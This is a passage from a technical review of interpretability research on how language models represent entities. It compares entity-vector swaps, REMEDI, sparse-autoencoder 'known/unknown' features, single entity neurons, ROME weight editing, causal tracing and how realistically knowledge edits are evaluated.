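In terms of odds, the typical error fell from a factor of about 18 to a factor of about 5.

The transfer depends on the particular entity. When Chen and colleagues instead added the difference from an unrelated replacement, the error was 3.269, higher than with no intervention. The transfer also depends on how the later layers process the receiving question. Copying the changes in the first question's output scores, without passing anything through those layers, left an error of 2.923.

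Results were similar in the other Qwen and Llama models, where the transfer removed 38 to 51% of the error across three sets of entities. In Gemma, it removed between −6 and 22% until the researchers restored the special token that normally begins the model's input. The figure then rose to between 58 and 69%, so the poor results were mostly due to the missing token.

### Why the transfer is incomplete

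A second version of the method copies the differences token by token, matching each token of the old name to the one at the same position in the new name, so both names must have the same number of tokens. At the input, it reproduces the replacement perfectly because the new name has the same embeddings in every question. The share of error it removes falls with depth, to between 46 and 70% halfway through the models.

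It would be easy to read this decline as a sign that entity vectors become tied to their questions. But the researchers also took the difference from the receiving question itself and inserted it only at the tokens of the name. This gives an upper benchmark for what a perfectly portable vector could achieve at those positions:

| Model | Borrowed change, all positions | Borrowed change, name only | Question's own change, name only |
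|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53% | 36% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 38% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 28% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 54% | 58% |

Each figure is the share of the no-change error that the intervention removes at half depth. Even the question's own change removes well under 100%, because much of the effect has already spread to the words after the name by this point. The borrowed change removes only two to seven percentage points less, so most of the shortfall comes from information having spread beyond the name rather than from differences between questions.

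The choice of prompt used to compute the change also mattered little. In the five models tested this way, hidden-state differences at the name removed 28 to 53% of the error when taken from prompts such as "Tell me about X.", almost the same as when taken from a question about another fact.

If a hidden state is the sum of a part for the entity and a part for the context, then adding the difference between two entities' vectors in one context should swap the entities in any other context. This nearly holds at the name's own tokens. Replacing the vectors outright, which also brings in the other question's context, gave almost the same errors as adding the difference. The context in the name's vectors therefore seems to have little effect on the answer in short factual questions. Longer texts that mention several entities may be different, since the vectors there also carry binding information.

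The depth results also fit the switch Agarwal reports. In Llama-3.1-8B, the question's own change at the name removed 32% of the error at half depth but only 2% at five eighths, about where Agarwal finds the switch in Llama-3-8B. But the decline begins much earlier, and a test that records only whether the answer changed can make a gradual handover look abrupt.

The route from the inserted change to the answer also differs between models. Chen and colleagues inserted the change at the name, then blocked the answer positions from attending to the name. In Qwen and Llama, only 3 to 15% of the benefit remained, so most of it must reach the answer positions directly from the name. In Gemma, more than half remained, apparently because other positions relay it.

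### New facts or just new words

Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in the hidden states should move the model's answers towards Rome for questions about location and towards antiquity for questions about age. A less useful vector might only make the model more likely to mention Rome, whatever the question. The average error can't distinguish these two cases, so Chen and colleagues split each change into two parts.

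Let $d_{\text{dev}}$ be the change for the developer question, measured towards "Oracle Corporation", and $d_{\text{lang}}$ the change for the programming-language question, measured towards "Java". Then

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{dev}} + d_{\text{lang}}\right), \qquad h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{dev}} - d_{\text{lang}}\right).$$

If each question moves 2 nats towards its own answer, $s = 2$ and $h = 0$. If both move 2 nats towards "Oracle Corporation", $s = 0$ and $h = 2$. So $s$ measures the part of the shift that depends on the question, and $h$ measures the part that both questions share.

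In the three small models, without the special starting token, the transfer mainly reproduced the shared part, cutting the error in $h$ by 34 to 62%. The error in $s$ fell by 9% in Qwen and rose by 11% in Llama and 10% in Gemma, but none of these three changes was clearly different from zero. We would expect this if the vector carried little more than the new entity's word associations.

Larger models did better. On the first set of entities, the transfer cut the error in $s$ by 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B. On two later sets it cut the error by about 35% in both models, while applying the change from an unrelated replacement cut it by at most 5%. With their starting token restored, the Gemma models also improved, by 36% and 49% on the first set. The weak results in small models are therefore partly due to the input format, not only to size.

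Another experiment tests the same point more directly. The researchers took the change at the name from neutral prompts like "Tell me about X." and added the same vectors to both questions, so any shift towards each question's own answer must come from how the later layers process those vectors. The error in $s$ fell in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and fell more than with random vectors or another entity's change. The result for the smallest Llama model was no longer significant after correcting for all 223 tests in the study. In the other models, the same change at a name helps the model answer different questions differently, which a general bias towards certain words could not do.

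### One vector or several

Chen and colleagues tested whether a single vector could replace the set of token-by-token changes. They tried 90 ways of constructing one, varying its direction, strength and the positions where they added it. For each model, they chose the best vector on one set of entities and tested it on two other sets. It removed 13 to 48% of the error, compared with 47 to 70% for the aligned changes. The aligned changes were significantly better in five of the six models, or four after correction for all the tests. Before correction, the only exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the single vector removed 45% of the error and the aligned changes removed 56%.

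The comparison somewhat favours the aligned changes because they also cover the words after the name. But the aligned changes still beat a simple single vector by 0.30 to 0.49 nats when the researchers restricted both to the name's tokens.

This seems to conflict with Wang and Xu, who apparently replaced whole names with one vector and nearly always got the expected answer. One possible reason is that they overwrote the old vectors, while Chen and colleagues added a difference to them. Let $z_i(A)$ be the vector at token $i$ of the old name and $n$ the last token. Adding the last token's difference everywhere gives

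$$z_i(A) + \left[z_n(B) - z_n(A)\right].$$

At the last token, the result equals $z_n(B)$, as intended. At earlier tokens, it is a mixture that still contains part of the old name and doesn't match anything the model would normally compute for $B$. Overwriting the hidden states instead removes the old parts completely.

The stricter measure is probably not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also checked how often the model's most likely next token matched the one it predicts after a real replacement. It matched 21 to 55% of the time with the single vector at the name's tokens, compared with 74 to 91% for aligned changes and 13 to 44% for no change. The choice of facts could matter, since Wang and Xu tested only facts the model knows. Scoring Wang and Xu's overwriting method with Chen's error measure would show whether one vector is enough.

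### Free generation

In most of these measurements, the researchers scored given answers instead of letting the model write its own. When the model wrote its own, adding the aligned changes from another question reproduced the exact answer to the edited question in only 5 to 23% of cases.

This figure understates how well the transfer works, because it counts two answers as different if they differ by a single word. It also includes many questions the models can't answer. Even with the new name in the text, the models' output contained a published correct answer in only 11 to 39% of cases. In those cases, the transfer also led to a correct answer 28 to 81% of the time, compared with 14 to 31% without the transfer. But in Llama-3.2-1B it made almost no difference (28% against 27%).

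The low accuracy is also a reason to be cautious about the main results. In the small models, the combined probability of the published answers was typically between about one in 40,000 and one in 250 million. The relative probability of "Java" and "Oracle Corporation" can therefore change a lot with little effect on what the model writes.

### How portable an entity is

The evidence favours a portable representation at the name's own tokens, at least for short questions and through roughly the first half of the model. It is less clear that this representation is a single vector. Each token of a multi-token name carries usable information about the entity, and the following words soon do too. Replacing only the vector at the name's last token leaves this other information in place, so the answer may change only partly even if that vector represents the entity completely.

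Each patching experiment here inserts a vector at the same layer it came from, so these results concern whether vectors can be moved between prompts, not between layers. Back-patching moves vectors between layers, but it wasn't designed to replace one entity with another.

A suitable test would take the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" from layer $i$ of Phi-2, write it over the vector of every token in "Eiffel tower" at layer $j$, and compare the result with the case $i = j$. Layer $j$ should be well below layer 24, where the model stops using the name's position. A swap that still worked when $i$ and $j$ were far apart would support the layer-agnostic hypothesis much more directly than any swap within a single layer.

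## Changing or suppressing what a model says about an entity

GPT-J normally describes Leonhard Euler as a mathematician. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) edited the hidden state at the end of his name, and the model then described him as an opera composer born in Venice. This kind of edit keeps the entity and changes what the model says about it, whereas a swap replaces the entity. Researchers have made such edits to hidden states, the features within them, single neurons and the model's weights.

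### Adding a fact to an entity's vector

Hernandez, Li and Andreas call their method REMEDI. To make a model treat someone called John as an oboist, they run it on the phrase "plays the oboe" and average the hidden states over the phrase. A linear map turns this average, $z_{\text{attr}}$, into a vector that they add at the last token of "John", at a single layer:

$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{John}} + W z_{\text{attr}} + b.$$

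The same $W$ and $b$ serve all entities and attributes. Each training example pairs a prompt with a continuation that fits the new attribute. If John plays the oboe, for instance, "John went to work at" might continue with "the concert hall". Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(t_{\text{new}}) + \lambda_1 \log p(t_{\text{old}}) + \lambda_2 D,$$

where $t_{\text{new}}$ is the continuation that fits the attribute, $t_{\text{old}}$ is what the model would have said before, and $D$ measures how much the edit disturbs the predictions between the name and the answer.

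In one test, the model ranked 28 occupations for a person identified only by first name. The prompt gave either the name alone or the name with a sentence from the person's biography. REMEDI computed its vector from that sentence in both cases. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct occupation first.

| Model | Biography in prompt, unedited | Biography in prompt, edited | Name only, unedited | Name only, edited |
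|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 8% | 8% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

The results for names alone are more informative, because nearly all the information the model can use comes from a single edited vector. In GPT-J, editing the vector works better than putting the biography in the unedited model's prompt (66% against 55%), and in Llama it works almost as well (64% against 71%).

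GPT-J's improvement from 55% to 71% is harder to interpret. REMEDI was trained on 5,000 biographies labelled with occupations, and in GPT-J its matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. $W$ may have learned to classify biographies from these labels, which the unedited model was not trained on. A linear classifier trained on the same averaged hidden states would show how much of the gain comes from learning to classify.

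The second test used CounterFact, a benchmark of false claims, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. After the edit, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 98% of the time, compared with 80% when the prompt stated the false claim instead. This measure is lenient because both answers can be improbable.

The edit also changed other things the model said about the entity. Similarity to the model's original descriptions was 24.8 with REMEDI, 40.5 when the prompt stated the new fact, and 7.5 when another entity's name replaced the original. By this rough measure, the edited entity is about halfway between the original and a different one.

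But some of these changes may be reasonable. In a further experiment on ordinary nouns, the researchers added features such as "is made of metal" to concepts such as an olive. Features that people associate with the added one, such as being shiny, became 7.1 percentage points more probable on average, while unrelated features barely changed. A side effect is therefore a failure of isolation only if it shouldn't follow from the edit, as coming from Venice shouldn't follow from being an opera composer.

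REMEDI requires only one layer where editing works. The researchers trained a separate editor for each layer. They chose layer 1 for CounterFact, where early layers did best, and layer 12 for occupations, where early and middle layers did about equally well. They don't report whether an editor trained for layer 1 would also work at layer 12.

The REMEDI paper does include a small test of reading across layers. The vector that REMEDI adds for a statement can also serve as a probe, by checking whether the entity's hidden state aligns better with a true statement or a false one. With CounterFact vectors from the layer-1 editor, the probe predicted the model's errors slightly better on hidden states from later layers. We would expect this if one probe works at several layers, but its predictions correlated with the actual errors at only 0.26. The paper compared layers using a different score,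 F1, on which a randomly initialised model did better than the trained one (0.54 against 0.39).

### Making a name seem known or unknown

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, changed whether a model answers questions about an entity. They used Google's Gemma 2 and sparse autoencoders trained on each of its layers. First they asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped all other entities.

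They then looked at which autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for known entities is

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities on which the feature is active. The score for unknown entities has the opposite sign. They selected features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was as high as possible, so that a feature for basketball players alone would not qualify. One of the selected features is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

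To test what these features do, the researchers added their directions to the hidden states of the chat version of the model:

- Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, many of which it would otherwise have tried to answer. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model invented an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.
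- Altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reuses an existing mechanism.

Attention seems to be part of that mechanism. Some attention heads copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended to the name less when the researchers added the "unknown" direction there, and more when they added the "known" direction. The stored facts may therefore be intact but harder for the model to retrieve. But in the refusal tests, the researchers also changed the vectors at the tokens that end the user's instruction, so some of the effect may not depend on the name's vector.

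The edits were also large, about twice the length of the hidden state. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original, the cosine between the hidden states before and after the edit is $1/\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 0.45$. An edit this large might disrupt the entity's representation whatever its direction, so the researchers compared the results with those from ten random features at the same strength.

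This kind of steering needs only one layer where the feature exists. The weight edit removed one direction from every layer, but this doesn't show that every layer uses it. Removing it only from the layer where it matters could have had the same effect.

These features could help explain why Morand's models fail to write out rare names. If the "unknown" feature is active on most failures, the model probably never formed a good representation of those entities. If the "known" feature is active on many of them, the problem is more likely in the decoding.

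### Suppressing one neuron

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$m = \sum_j a_j w_j,$$

where $a_j$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds to the input and $w_j$ is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one particular entity. They call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

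They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. After standardising each activation against 399 general prompts, they ranked the neurons by

$$S_j = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

which is high for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to an entity whatever the prompt asks about it. The top neuron became the candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the candidates for 198 of 200 popular entities were in layers 0 to 5, counting from zero. The exceptions were "Power" in layer 22 and "Saw" in layer 27.

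Multiplying a cell's activation by a negative number suppresses the cell. A factor of −3 on the candidate cell for Barack Obama cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed automated checks that required a substantial loss of recall for the matching entity without destabilising the model.

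The other 69 cells failed these checks. The researchers left them out of their next experiment and don't break down the reasons for the failures. The check for whether a cell is in an early layer can explain at most two of them, "Power" and "Saw". At least 67 cells must have failed for other reasons, such as too little effect on recall or too much damage to the model's output. These include the candidates for Berlin, China and George Washington, so obscurity alone doesn't explain the failures.

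The model may still have an entity cell for Berlin despite these failures. The ranking may have picked the wrong neuron, especially since Yona and colleagues report using only two prompts per entity, and a neuron can seem very consistent across two measurements by chance. The information could also be spread over several neurons, in which case suppressing one would do little.

Yona and colleagues present the 131 successes as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But multiplying a cell's activation by −3 changes its contribution from $a_j w_j$ to $-3a_j w_j$, which is four times the change from switching the cell off. The model must then recall facts about Obama while the cell adds the opposite of its usual vector. Setting the activation to zero would test necessity better and be easier to compare with Morand's knockouts, where switching off the output of any single layer after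 the first made little difference.

In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the entity's name with "X" in questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?" and set the vector at "X" to an average over entities. They then activated a single cell. On 109 questions that the model answered correctly with the real name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time when they activated the entity's own cell, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's cell or none. The 63% is probably somewhat too high, because they tried several activation strengths, up to 200 times the cell's usual departure from the average, and kept the best for each entity.

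Whether the cells stand for entities or for words is less clear. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share the same top candidate neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the last token. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and the cell for Paris also ranked first when the researchers wrote the city's name in other scripts. In at least some cases, then, the cells must respond to more than the final word.

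The results also depend on the model. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but models from other families gave much weaker results. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells passed the suppression checks, and activating the cell restored recall for only 5 of those entities. In OLMo-7B, 37 cells passed, and activation restored recall for 23 of those entities.

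An entity cell is in one layer, and the method requires only that later layers respond to its output. Intermediate layers may transform that output first, so the experiments don't show that the layers share a format.

### Editing the weights

The edits described so far last only while the researcher intervenes, except where Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) also changes the model permanently, but does so to replace a single fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), on the theory that MLPs in certain layers store facts about an entity and retrieve them at the last token of its name.

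To find those layers, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of the entity's name, then restored some of the original activations to see whether the answer recovered. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring activations in the early to middle layers helped most.

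Suppose they want the model to place the Space Needle in Rome. At the chosen layer, the MLP's last step multiplies a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce its output $v = Wk$. ROME then involves three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record $k$ at the last token of "Space Needle".
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for an output $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. Change $W$ so that it produces $v^*$ from $k$:

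$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the inputs that $W$ receives on ordinary text. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. If we multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k$, the fraction reduces to $v^* - Wk$ and the result is $v^*$, as intended. For any other input $k'$, the output changes by

$$\frac{k'^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}\,(v^* - Wk).$$

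The change is small when $k'$ has little in common with $k$, but the edit could also make the model place a similar landmark in Rome. When Hernandez, Li and Andreas compared ROME with REMEDI, ROME changed facts about related entities in about 21% of cases. REMEDI avoids this because it alters only the hidden state at one mention.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2. The edits generalised best at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had located the facts, and they took this as confirmation of their theory.

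### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each of several layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at those layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

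$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

In GPT-J, the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there works, which is evidence against the idea that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

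The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. This doesn't change the practical conclusion that the edits worked even though many facts appeared to be outside the layers that ROME normally edits.

Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task. In one, they gave the model a noisy version of the name and trained it to give the true answer, which closely resembles causal tracing. Tracing did help predict success in this variant, but the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

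ROME computes a new $k$ and searches for a new $v^*$ at each layer, so each edit can adapt to that layer's format. Its success at nearly every layer therefore doesn't show that entity representations are layer-agnostic. Researchers could test for a shared format by finding $v^*$ at layer 6 and making layer 17 produce it.

### Several routes to the same fact

A fact may not have a single location in a model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses 2,000 prompts per model to study how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B retrieve facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

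They first looked for the layer after which the name needs no more processing. They froze the name's vectors by copying the hidden states at its tokens after a given layer into all later layers. On average, the model could still answer correctly when they froze the vectors after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

They then searched below that point for a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. The name's vectors passed only through these layers, and the skipped layers received vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact. The resulting paths averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding layer. At least one layer was unnecessary in 33% of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's.

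When the path could end later, a different set of layers also worked for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. It is unclear whether the models ever use them without intervention.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. If a fact depends on several steps, changing any necessary step can make an edit succeed, even if most of the information comes from elsewhere. For example, if layers 2, 4 and 5 together produce "German" for Merkel, an edit at layer 5 could change the answer to "French" without changing what layers 2 and 4 store. The researchers haven't tested this by editing the models.

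Their explanation works less well for edits in late layers. ROME still succeeded at layer 25 of GPT-J, while the paths in Llama and Qwen usually end much earlier. A simpler possibility is that the edit overrides the fact. The residual stream at the name becomes

$$z + (v^* - v),$$

so the old fact may still be in $z$, but the search for $v^*$ has made the added vector strong enough to outweigh it. It doesn't matter which layer supplied the old fact, provided that some later layer still reads from this position. This would also explain why ROME can work in layers where Agarwal found that swapping in another entity's vector no longer had much effect. An ordinary entity vector isn't optimised to change the answer, but $v^*$ is.

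The freezing experiments also bear on whether later layers can use an entity's earlier vectors. In a stricter version, the researchers copied the name's vectors from the end of the path into all later layers and gave the earlier layers vectors for a different entity. Llama still answered correctly 56% of the time and Qwen 44%. When the researchers copied the same vectors into every layer, including those before the source layer, the figures were 63% and 37%.

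This is fairly good evidence that vectors are usable across layers, and it comes from complete runs of the model with no trained reader. If the format changed completely after layer 5, we would expect few of these answers to remain correct. But the researchers moved the vectors at all tokens of the name, so the result doesn't show that one vector is enough. A correct answer also requires only that some later layer, possibly the next one up, can use the vectors. The failures could mean that the format has changed or that the model needs information from intermediate stages, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

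The vectors for a name can also support the right answer even when the name can't be read from them. Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the entity's full name along each path and found it in only 13% of cases in Llama and 9% in Qwen. These figures are probably too low, because written prompts often miss names that a learned prompt would recover.

### Edits under realistic conditions

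Published success rates for weight editing are often close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this success comes from how researchers test the edits. The team collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the answers Llama-2-7B-chat got wrong. When the edited model answered in the ordinary way, only 38.5% of its answers were correct on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

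The usual tests help the model in several ways. The most important is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous token at each step, whatever the model wrote. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right when the earlier ones are correct. It scores 80% on average with teacher forcing, but gets the whole answer right only about 51% of the time ($0.8^3$) when it writes the answer on its own. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model adds afterwards doesn't count against it. They ask the question exactly as it appeared in the edit and give partial credit.

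The table shows the results for a refined version of ROME in Llama-2-7B-chat. QAEdit is the new dataset, and the last column gives results for reworded questions.

| Dataset | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 96% | 74% | 66% |
| CounterFact | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| QAEdit | 96% | 59% | 41% |

Scores also fell on the two older benchmarks, so the new questions are not the main cause of the drop. ROME did better than most of the methods. GRACE and WISE, two newer methods, scored 1% and 22% on QAEdit, mainly because the model gave the correct answer and then continued with something false. Edits also interfere with one another. After 1,000 edits to the same model, the average success rate was about 10%.

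Yang and colleagues did not test REMEDI or entity cells, but the evaluations of those methods were similarly lenient. The REMEDI tests ranked a fixed list of occupations or compared two answers, and the entity-cell experiments checked only the first token. We don't know how often either method would produce a correct answer in free conversation.

Some newer architectures may be easier to edit. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that looks up learned vectors for short sequences of tokens and feeds them into its layers. They changed only the vectors for sequences that end at the last token of the entity's name. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97% of reworded ones. Its score on unrelated questions fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. But CounterFact is one of the benchmarks on which Yang and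 colleagues found inflated results, and nobody has yet run that group's realistic test on these edits.

This method looks up edits by the text rather than by a hidden state, so it doesn't rely on a layer-agnostic entity representation. It would miss an edit stored under "Paris" when the text contains "the City of Lights", unless the researchers had edited that phrase too. Cai and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when about 2% of reworded prompts triggered none of the edited vectors for the fact. These prompts accounted for half of the failures on reworded questions.
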